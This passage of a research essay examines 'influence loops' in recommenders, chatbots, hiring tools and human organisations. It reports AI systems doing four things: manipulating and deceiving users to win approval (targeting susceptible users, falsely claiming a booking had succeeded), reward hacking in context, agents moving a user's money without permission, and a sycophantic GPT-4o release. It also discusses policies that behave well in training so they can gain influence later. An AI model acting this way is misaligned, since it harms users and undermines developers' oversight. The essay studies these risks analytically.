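The outer step made the recommenders accurate sooner. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the user base had usually collapsed to a single type. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulation's rules make some drift inevitable, so the relevant result is the extra drift that came with selection.

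Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those that had gone through selection showed this extra drift only above 60% accuracy, and below that level they changed users less than the others did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only relatively strong learners can take advantage of the revealed incentive. This fits Christiano's expectation that a system needs some sophistication before seeking influence helps it, although a recommender that predicts clicks is much simpler than a policy that understands the world. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

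Unlike the recommenders in the earlier simulations, these can gain influence through their effects on users. A recommender whose users have become easier to predict is more accurate, which makes it more likely to be copied. This completes an influence loop, though only within a training run. The recommenders don't get more decisions to make, because exactly one user still arrives at each step. Whether any of these learners counts as an agent is a separate question.

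Context swapping had no significant effect here on the speed or extent of the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning in runs without that training. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Real user groups would probably diverge too, so this failure matters more than the method's successes in the unit tests.

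### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

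The conversations covered therapy, booking help, advice about risky actions and political questions, with about 128,000 starting points. When harmful answers could win over all the simulated users, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

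Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users resistant, so that they disliked harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful answers almost exclusively to them. The highest possible rating required treating the two groups differently, because susceptible users rated harmful answers highly and the other 98% would have penalised them. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

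Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data was often more effective. In the booking conversations, however, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned the subtler tactic of steering people away from booking at all. Christiano had warned of a similar problem, that filtering selects for whatever gets past the filter.

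Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models. The model with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved benchmark scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations largely unchanged. These tests average over ordinary prompts, so they can easily miss behaviour that appears only with particular people.

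Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so a quirk of one small model can't explain it. The lack of real users is a bigger limitation. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they accept that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users would need to respond this way. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

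The experiment is good evidence that selection for approval can produce behavior that exploits weaknesses in whoever gives the approval. It is much weaker evidence of influence-seeking in Christiano's sense, because the simulated users could not come back more often or hand over more decisions. A habit triggered by certain cues also fits the description of a kludge at least as well as that of a general drive for influence.

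### Optimisation without further training

Selection can also take place while a model is in use, without any change to its parameters. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls one result of this *in-context reward hacking*. A language model acts, sees the outcome and acts again with that outcome in its prompt. Let R measure the stated goal and S the harmful side effects. In-context reward hacking has occurred if both are higher at the end of the sequence than at the start:

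R(end) > R(start) and S(end) > S(start)

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news topics in the style of four American news outlets. After each attempt, GPT-3.5 judged whether the new tweet was more engaging than the previous one, and the more engaging one became the starting point for the next attempt. Over about ten rounds, both engagement and toxicity rose. The average toxicity score stayed near or below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the typical tweet was still fairly mild by this measure.

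Asking GPT-4 to avoid toxic language reduced the effect without eliminating it. Among three sizes of Claude 3, toxicity was worse in the larger models, which Pan attributes to their being better at following an incomplete instruction. But the prompt asked for a more engaging tweet every time, so some of the escalation may come from repeating that request and would happen even without information about how readers had reacted.

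A second set of experiments avoids this problem. Pan gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents 144 simulated tasks that used software tools, then made some of the tools return errors. The agents often found another way to finish the task. One agent had too little money in an account to make a payment, so it took money from another account without asking the user. In runs with three errors, violations of the user's implicit limits tended to become more severe after each error. The agents came up with these violations themselves, since the error messages didn't instruct them to break any limits.

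Pan writes that feedback loops like these later led to misalignment in two products, Grok and Codex. But the experiments don't give successful agents more tasks or run them for longer. If the operator starts a new session without the old outputs, the optimisation starts over. It could become an influence loop only if someone preserved the successful behaviour, for example by saving the best-performing prompts or by giving more work to the agents that finish the most tasks.

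### Whether selection sees the effects of deployment

This view may seem irrelevant to systems that finish training before release. If the training data are fixed, a model cannot change them, and it gets no extra credit in training for users it would win later. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the model has no incentive to change the data. For example, a screening tool trained on last year's applications gains nothing in training from the votes its future hires will cast.

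The objection holds for systems that learn from the effects they have had. It is weaker against Christiano's argument, because a policy that understands how developers select policies could behave well in training because it expects to gain influence afterwards. Such a policy would need no data from deployment, but it would already have to care about what happens after training and be able to plan for it. None of the experiments on recommenders or user feedback directly tests for such a policy.

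Another reply doesn't rely on foresight. Developers keep selecting after training ends, when they compare candidate models, test them on customers and reuse customers' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

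User feedback affected both the model's training and the decision to launch it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. It then tried the candidate model on a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. Selection therefore did depend on some effects of deployment.

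OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the user ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery, though it cannot say how much each change contributed. The company began restoring the previous version within days and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. People can evidently still select against a model that users like, at least when the fault is this visible.

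These channels differ in strength. Ratings used as a reward can shape a model through very many small updates, but they mostly capture how a user feels soon after a reply. In its first statement about the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Carroll and colleagues note that longer horizons give a system more opportunity to manipulate, since no recommender can get a person addicted in one step. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

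Developers choosing between finished models can consider longer-term effects, such as whether people keep using the product, but they rarely make such choices. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If influence-seekers began as 1% of candidates and were 1.1 times as likely to pass each launch decision, five launches would bring them to only 1.6%. Selection between finished models is therefore weak on its own unless the advantage is large or there are many candidates. But if a system kept learning after release, every day of use could be another round of selection.

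Product tests may also favour versions that change their users. In the unit tests, population-based training favoured cooperation even when it looked at a single round, because each learner's earlier moves affected its later results. The same is true of a product test that keeps the same users on the same version for weeks. By the end, a version that has made its users more predictable or more dependent will look better than its rival, even if the company measures only the final day. Moving users between versions during the test would weaken that advantage, though the simulated news feed suggests that swapping may fail once the groups have become too different.

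## The view that these loops are a form of bias

In the simulated news feed, the user base usually collapsed to a single type of user. Fairness researchers have modelled a similar pattern, in which groups drop out of automated systems, since at least 2018, and they treat the result as self-reinforcing bias. If influence loops are just another case of this, the field's existing measurements and remedies should be enough to deal with them.

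### Outcomes known only for those selected

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term *selective labels* for outcomes that are available only after a particular decision, so that the records cover a non-random part of the population. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem called verification bias, in which a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is because only some patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists more examples from child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and hiring.

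Missing outcomes make automated bail systems hard to evaluate. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court, so nobody can check a program's decision to release them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) offers a way around this that uses differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80. The program can pick out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the stricter judge's 80, because the outcomes for both groups are on record.

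Giving extra weight to under-represented cases worked for the policing software because every neighbourhood had some chance of a visit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the records include everything the decision-maker knew. If nobody with a certain profile ever got a loan, there are no repayments to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with decisions on which experts consistently agree. This helps only if the experts agree for good reasons, since a prejudice they all share would look the same in the data.

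D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. This matters for influence as well as fairness, because the more decisions a system takes over, the less its owner knows about how an alternative would have done. If one screening tool takes over all of a firm's hiring, for example, no lenient manager is left whose extra hires would show whether the tool rejects good candidates.

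### Groups that leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the same pattern as in the earlier example of the voice assistant that loses the speakers it misunderstands. A model trained to minimise average error can do well overall while making many errors for a small group, and that group then shrinks. For each group,

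users next round = users now × ν(error) + newcomers

where ν(error) is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's error rises.

In the simplest example, a service has two groups of users, one whose ideal setting is −1 and one whose ideal is +1. Everyone gets the same setting, which is the average of the current users' ideals. The error is the squared distance from a user's ideal, and the fraction who stay each round is e^(−error). With equal groups, the setting is 0 and everyone has an error of 1. This is fair but unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the setting moves towards its ideal, so its members stay longer and the others leave sooner. Near the fair point, each round multiplies a small lead by 3/e, an increase of about 10%.

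With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, the fair point has 1,582 users in each group. Once the balance tips, the losing group shrinks to about 1,019, nearly all of them newcomers. The winning group keeps growing by almost 1,000 a round because hardly anyone leaves. A real market would eventually run out of newcomers, but until then the company would see rising user numbers and an average error falling towards zero. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also notes that overall accuracy can improve as the badly served group shrinks.

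Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began equally accurate for two groups of equal size. In most runs, accuracy for whichever group had become the minority fell quickly after about 300 rounds. Their remedy trains the model against the least favourable mixture of its data. In practice, it ignores people for whom the model's errors are small and gives extra weight to those for whom they are largest, without needing to know who belongs to which group. With this change, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%.

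Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the remedy on people. A thousand online participants retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete tool, and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation based on their answers, the remedy raised retention in the African-American English group from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss in the other group. But no participant could leave the tool during the study, and the researchers assigned the dialects, so participants may not have spoken the one they typed. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, where the people with the largest errors may not be the group that has historically faced discrimination.

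### Fair rules with delayed effects

A rule that treats groups equally today can leave one of them worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) show this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* with a bank that lends to two groups. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80%.

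Loans between these two thresholds cost the bank money but help borrowers. When the chance of repayment is below two thirds, loans hurt both. At 60%, for example, the borrower's score drops by an average of 15 points. A bank that only wants profit never makes these loans, but if it must lend to both groups at the same rate, it may have to make them in the group with lower scores.

In a simulation Liu and colleagues ran on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, lending to each group at the same rate lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers. Equalising lending rates only among people who would repay did not. When the bank's loss on a default was ten times its profit on a repaid loan, neither rule caused harm. Liu and colleagues also prove that neither rule is better in every setting, and that both are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.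 Their model covers a single round and assumes that being refused a loan does not change a person's score on average.

People may also change in response to a rule. Microsoft Research describes a 2020 model in which a university admits students by test score. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. The university starts with a threshold of 1400, which gives the first group less reason to study. The next year, the university finds fewer qualified applicants between 1200 and 1500 and raises the threshold to 1500, which discourages the first group further. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified helps the disadvantaged group in this model. Giving each group its own threshold can backfire if test scores are an imperfect guide, because it may keep the rate of qualification low.

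Fairness research already deals with feedback, changing populations and remedies that misfire, but much less with the standing of the system that makes the decisions. The bank and the university make all the decisions throughout, and nobody considers replacing them.

### A hiring platform with 156 employers

Vendors seldom share real hiring data. An exception is pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data but had no right to edit or veto the research.

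Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which leaves out 41.8% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications each and managers could not have read them all. However, the researchers did not see the employers' final decisions.

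The study measured racial disparities using the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidance. A position shows adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. No group fell below 80% when all positions were pooled, but among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to such positions. If these applications had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group's, about 40,800 more would have received a recommendation.

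These disparities appeared even though the games don't ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model. Their true extent is probably greater, since only about 40% of applicants stated their race. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers write that the tools increase racial bias. Their paper supports a weaker claim, because it has no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

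The study also examines *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The fear is that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline with each position's actual rejection rate, and found that applicants were rejected everywhere more often than it predicted for every number of applications.

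Some of this comes from the product's design. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against them many times. It also used 42 of its models for more than one company. To see whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. However, an applicant would need about 25 realistic applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

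It is less clear how much of the excess comes from monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US firms. Total rejection was no more common there than it would be if firms decided independently. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one would probably face repeated rejection from separate human recruiters too. Bommasani and colleagues accept that lacking a measure of applicant quality limits this finding, though it does not affect the racial disparities.

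*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different doubt. Firms that share a ranking still compete for the people at the top, so those that lose their first choice move down the list. If five firms with one vacancy each choose among ten candidates, five people get jobs whether or not the firms rank them alike. This argument applies to final hiring decisions but less well to a fixed cut-off like pymetrics's, which can reject someone at every firm no matter how many vacancies remain. The paper also cites an unpublished argument by Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, that discrimination cannot account for all the harms of monoculture.

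This fits the distinction between bias and influence. The study shows that one vendor had a lot of influence over who was considered for jobs. It does not show that the people its tools recommended brought it more clients, or that its position grew because of its selections. Training on current employees could start a feedback loop, since a later model could learn from people whom an earlier one recommended. But this would shape whom the tool prefers, and its influence would grow only if employers decided to use it more.

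### Where bias and influence loops come apart

Bias and influence loops can each exist without the other. Comparing one batch of decisions with a standard can be enough to reveal bias, but an influence loop shows up only over time.

| | No influence loop | Influence loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias between groups** | A written driving test with confusing wording fails capable drivers who are not native speakers. The law requires the test, and those who pass have no say over it. | The service in Hashimoto and colleagues' example moves towards one group's ideal setting. That group stays, and the service makes decisions for more people every round. |
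| **No bias between groups** | A laboratory test rejects infected blood donations and is equally accurate for all donors. A regulator decides whether to keep using it. | A hiring tool favours its own supporters, who are equally common in every racial group and equally good at the job. Staff vote on keeping the tool. |

The hiring tool is the least familiar of these cases. Suppose half of each racial group supports the tool, and supporters and non-supporters work equally well. If the tool selects 30% of supporters and 20% of everyone else, it selects 25% of each racial group. An auditor who checked for racial disparities and poor hires would find neither, even though each intake would give the tool more votes.

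A selector can also become entrenched by being accurate. Suppose a tool picks excellent staff, and managers who see its hires succeed let it do more of the hiring. Their reliance is justified at first, but once the tool does all the hiring, the firm can't see how the people it rejects would have performed, a problem known as selective labels. If the job later changes and a rival tool would choose better, the firm's records will contain only the first tool's reasonably successful hires, so managers can remain confident in it long after it has stopped being the best choice.

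### Bias in the system's own favour

Someone could reply that an influence loop is still bias, with the system itself as the beneficiary. By this standard, a system must not favour people who will extend its use, and the hiring tool that prefers its supporters clearly does. One way to test this reply is to compare the tool's influence in two versions of the hiring example, one where the tool doesn't prefer its supporters and another where the people it selects can't affect its future use.

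Case (a) of that example raises a problem for this view. The tool is biased in its own favour by this standard, but its influence never grows, because outsiders decide whether to keep it.

In case (c), where applicants mirror the staff and the staff vote, supporters make up 68.5% of the staff after ten years. If the firm then removes the tilt, new hires match the existing staff, so the share stays at 68.5% and the tool still wins every vote. If the firm instead keeps the tilt and gives the vote to an outside board, the supporters' share continues to rise but no longer protects the tool.

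Case (b) differs because the applicant pool is always half supporters. Without the tilt, half of new hires are supporters, so the staff drift back towards 50% and the tool's share of hiring falls too. Removing the tilt can therefore undo past growth if new people keep arriving from outside, but not if new hires mirror the existing staff. Cutting the return path stops the growth in both cases.

The reply is right that a tool that selected people at random would have no tilt, and so could not systematically bring in people who favoured it. But a tilt need not be a fault. The accurate tool tilts towards good workers, which is why managers give it more hiring, and removing that tilt would make it useless. A better remedy would be to fill, say, a tenth of vacancies without the tool and compare the results. This would supply some of the missing outcomes and make the tool's future depend on how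 well it does against an alternative.

Treating every loop as bias would therefore sometimes lead to the wrong repair. It could also be wrong to treat a case of bias as a loop. For example, giving an outside board control over a screening tool would not by itself help Black applicants whom the tool rates unfairly low.

### What audits and Article 15 can detect

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 provides for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Bommasani and colleagues' pooled selection rates for pymetrics give these ratios:

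| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

All four ratios are above the 0.8 threshold in the federal guidance, although the ratios for many individual positions were not. Pooling can hide disparities completely. If 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants are selected for one job, and the reverse for another, the combined ratio is 1 when both jobs have equal numbers of applicants from each group. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for each position, but the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers. The researchers add that the law has had limited effect partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

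Even a separate calculation for each position would not detect the tool that favours its supporters. The tool selects 25% of each racial group, so its impact ratio would be 1 in every audit while supporters took over the staff. The audit might miss the tool even if support were partly correlated with race. If 80% of one group and 40% of another were supporters, the tool would select 28% and 24% of them, a ratio of 0.86. A much stronger correlation would push the ratio below 0.8, but the audit would then show only a racial disparity, without measuring the tool's share of hiring or its chances of renewal.

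The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or at least minimise, the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. Predictive policing software that retrains on records from patrols it directed is close to what this clause describes, provided the law classes the system as high-risk.

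Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start of the high-risk requirements, but the EU has since postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

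The clause would cover some influence loops, but only through their effect on the system's input data. A screening tool with fixed parameters doesn't keep learning, so the clause doesn't apply to it, even if the people hired through it vote to keep it. It is debatable whether a system continues to learn if its vendor trains a new version each year. If a tool keeps learning and applicants come to resemble the staff, as in case (c), its outputs influence its future inputs, but a regulator would still have to regard a preference for supporters as bias. The vote itself affects whether the firm keeps the tool and is not an input to it.

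The clause's place in Article 15 may narrow it further. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in that article and interprets its robustness requirement as resilience against disruptions to performance. An influence loop need not disrupt performance. The accurate hiring tool, for example, gains influence because it performs well.

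Bommasani and colleagues recommend, among other things, that government agencies monitor how common algorithmic monoculture is in hiring. Doing this every year would come closer to detecting such growth, because it would show whether one vendor's tools were making a growing share of decisions. Finding out whether the tools' own selections caused the growth would also require records of who chose to renew the tools and how those people got their jobs.

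## The view that people and organisations gain the power

On the fourth view of influence loops, a screening tool is only an instrument, and the power goes to the people who must decide to renew it, those who earn money when it is renewed, and their organisations.

Much of the case for this view is historical. People were choosing their own voters and successors long before computers existed, often deliberately. The rest concerns what software cannot do. A ranking algorithm does not own shares, sign contracts or spend the profit it helps to make, and the company running it can rewrite it or switch it off. If this view is right, one can explain an influence loop by finding out who profits from it, and break it by taking away their control over the selection.

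### How Michels's leaders stay in place

In the classic account, the sociologist Robert Michels argues that even organisations devoted to democracy end up under the control of a few leaders. He sets out this "iron law of oligarchy" in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*. His case study was the German Social Democratic Party, where he was an active member from 1902 to 1907. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), it was the first socialist party with a million members.

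The process begins with size, because ten thousand members cannot meet in one place to debate every decision and so choose delegates. Early labour groups controlled their delegates closely. In leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four fifths of the votes to be elected, and could not negotiate with employers until every member had signed a written authority. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each would learn enough to take over. Some English unions rotated their delegates or chose them by lot, which stopped leaders from bringing in allies.

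These safeguards fell out of use as the work became harder. Leaders in parliament learned about taxation and foreign policy while other party members were busy with their jobs, and nobody could replace the leaders at short notice. Michels regards this indispensability as a leader's main source of power. Leaders could exploit it by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy gave up their seats after a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected 21 of them.

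Leaders also influenced who could succeed them. From 1906 the German party ran a school in Berlin for future officials, which gave preference to people who already held office. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement. Another 49 got jobs in the party or the unions as soon as the course ended, and the remaining 40 went back to manual work. In some places, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and ordinary members rarely objected. Leaders also claimed the right to approve parliamentary candidates before local branches could nominate them.

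Experienced deputies knew how to word a motion or keep an awkward subject off the agenda. Leaders pressed dissenting colleagues to publish only in newspapers that the leadership controlled. When young socialists started their own movement, party and union leaders set up a committee to guide it and took eight of the twelve seats.

This is an influence loop because leaders affect who attends the congress, where members could in theory turn against them. Unlike the screening tool in the hiring example, which kept its place by gaining supporters, Michels's leaders can keep theirs with few supporters if nobody else is qualified to do the job.

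Michels attributes leaders' power more to technical necessity than to ambition. He thinks the party schools widened the gap between leaders and members without anyone intending it, and that a leader who sincerely offers to resign still ends up stronger.

Michels's evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He mostly collects examples and explains away those that don't fit. In 1905, coal miners in the Ruhr went on strike against the wishes of their union leaders. Michels replies that the leaders had been threatening a strike for months, so the miners naturally thought they had approval. He may be right, but if he can treat almost any revolt as a misunderstanding, it is hard to say what evidence would refute him. Jacobin accepts the weaker claim that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional officials.

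### A union with two parties

The best-known counter-example is the International Typographical Union, a large North American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, the union had two active political parties of its own.

Looking back on the study, Lipset (1988) recalls that he turned to Michels to understand why movements that promised more democracy often did the opposite once they held power. He thought Michels had the best explanation. But the large union he studied governed itself through an elaborate democratic system, which meant that the iron law "was not made of iron".

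The researchers surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York in the early 1950s, as well as shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. They sampled workplaces instead of individuals to compare similar men in different surroundings, such as large and small shops. Men with comparable personal traits behaved differently depending on the group they worked in. Michels had attributed members' passivity partly to their psychology and, in the German case, to national character. The survey suggests that their surroundings, which an organisation can change, also matter.

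A second party can also give members experienced candidates who don't owe their positions to the current leaders, which Michels thought members lacked. This fits his remark that leaders always beat the members as long as the leaders stay united, because in a union with two parties the leaders are divided.

One union that escaped oligarchy is enough to refute a law that organisations always become oligarchies, but they may still tend to. Lipset describes this union as the most democratic labour organisation in North America at the time, so it is weak evidence of how often other unions escape oligarchy.

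### The circular flow of power

Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922. The post was a managerial one, meant to bring order to the administration, supervise staff and enforce decisions, but Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* describes how quickly it became a power base. Historians sometimes call the usual explanation a "circular flow of power". Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, gives its first two steps, and the party's formal structure supplies the third:

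1. Stalin appointed party secretaries and gave them security of tenure.
2. In return, the secretaries voted for him at party congresses.
3. Each congress elected a Central Committee, which confirmed the party's leaders, including the General Secretary.
4. Stalin could then make the next round of appointments from a stronger position, and remove his rivals.

This case has every link of an influence loop, with the congress votes feeding influence back to the start. Every step is also deliberate, so it is perhaps the best example for anyone who thinks people usually plan such loops.

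The archives, which opened in the 1990s, cast doubt on the first step. The party grew from about 20,000 members at the time of the February Revolution in 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, describes how Stalin's office, the Secretariat, could barely cope with setting up personnel records and finding staff for a rapidly expanding network of regional organisations. It mostly assigned people "completely blindly", in a phrase from the party archive. Harris finds very little evidence that Stalin used the Secretariat to appoint people for their loyalty to him.

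If loyalty did not affect appointments, the covariance in Price's equation was zero, and the appointments could not have raised the share of Stalin's supporters among the secretaries. But many secretaries did support him, and Harris explains this by a dispute that began in 1923. Leon Trotsky, Stalin's main rival, demanded that members elect all party committees and that the party stop assigning officials from above. Secretaries in the provinces thought this would be disastrous. Most members had little education, capable administrators were scarce, and infighting often paralysed local organisations. The party usually dealt with infighting by moving the quarrelling officials elsewhere, which Trotsky's proposals would have prevented. The secretaries backed the leadership's majority, which included Stalin, and raised few objections when the party expelled Trotsky in 1927.

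The Secretariat still mattered as a source of information about what officials wanted. Davies and Harris, in *Joseph Stalin*, write that Stalin encouraged the officials' dislike of internal democracy and used it to frustrate his rivals. The officials did therefore add to Stalin's power, but more because of shared interests than personal loyalty. Almost anyone in a secretary's job had reasons to oppose Trotsky's plan, however he had got the job. A selector can therefore gain support without favouring its supporters, if the position it fills gives people a reason to support it.

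Officials found it hard to withdraw their support for Stalin. When he imposed the impossible targets of the First Five-Year Plan, they became less sure that he served their interests. But they had already helped to undermine the party's internal democracy, and they could do little to oppose him.

The lack of documents that Harris points to is only moderate evidence against favouritism, because someone who hands out jobs to loyal followers need not write down the reason. A few carefully chosen appointments in important places could have mattered even if thousands of others were made blindly. Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, agrees that earlier accounts may have exaggerated the Secretariat's role, but thinks that revisionist historians in the 1980s played down Stalin's power too much.

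Rees also describes a more direct manoeuvre. In 1928, when Stalin faced opposition in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, he gave votes there to members of another committee. This changed the electorate without waiting for appointments to take effect at the next congress.

### Managers who choose people like themselves

These loops can also arise where nobody is trying to win a vote. Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), a study of a large American industrial company, explains why its managers kept promoting people who resembled them. A manager's work is hard to measure, and much of it involves decisions with uncertain results. Managers therefore need colleagues whose judgement they trust, and they find it easiest to trust people with a similar background and manner. Kanter called the result "homosocial reproduction".

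Those who win promotion later decide on promotions themselves, under the same uncertainty. The group keeps control of the company's senior jobs, although each manager may sincerely believe that he is choosing the best candidate. This way of choosing, and the influence of the kind of people it favours, can persist even if no individual manager gains from it. Kanter's account also suggests that if the company could measure managers' work more reliably, those deciding on promotions would have less need to rely on similarity, even if their motives stayed the same.

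### A search engine that ranked its owner's product first

The Google Shopping case is a modern example in which software did the ranking. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in online search. The Commission found that Google had placed its own price-comparison service prominently in its search results and had demoted rival services using algorithms that it did not apply to its own. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

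Prominent placement brought visitors to Google's service, and visitors bring in money from retailers. The ranking algorithm did not make more decisions as a result, because people searched just as much whichever service came first. The company gained from the placement, so the Commission fined it and ordered it to treat rivals equally.

Google maintained that its changes improved search results for users. The Commission did not have to prove that Google intended to harm competitors, because abuse of dominance is an objective concept under EU law.

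The same distinction between an action and its consequences applies to the older cases:

| Case | What people did on purpose | What they need not have intended |
|---|---|---|
| German party leaders | Nominated one another as congress delegates | A lack of qualified people outside the leadership |
| Party school in Berlin | Trained competent officials | A separate class of leaders |
| Circular flow, usual account | Appointed secretaries to secure their votes | Nothing essential |
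| Circular flow, as Harris revises it | Opposed elections that threatened stable administration | The loss of any means to challenge Stalin |
| Kanter's managers | Chose colleagues they could trust | A senior management closed to other kinds of people |
| Google Shopping | Gave the company's own service the best position | Harm to rivals, which the Commission could establish without proving intent |

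Somebody made a conscious choice in every row of the table, but the loop itself was clearly the aim only in the usual account of Stalin's rise. The claim that such loops are usually deliberate therefore needs qualifying. The claim that people and organisations gained the power is better supported, because it is true of every row, whatever they intended.

### When power belongs to whoever controls the system

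In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a test for who holds power when software makes decisions. He focuses on power over others, which at a minimum means being able to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. Someone can exercise it by affecting people's interests directly, changing their options, or shaping what they believe and want. People now use software in all three ways. For example, a government can use it to allocate housing, and a social network can use it to suggest whom to follow.

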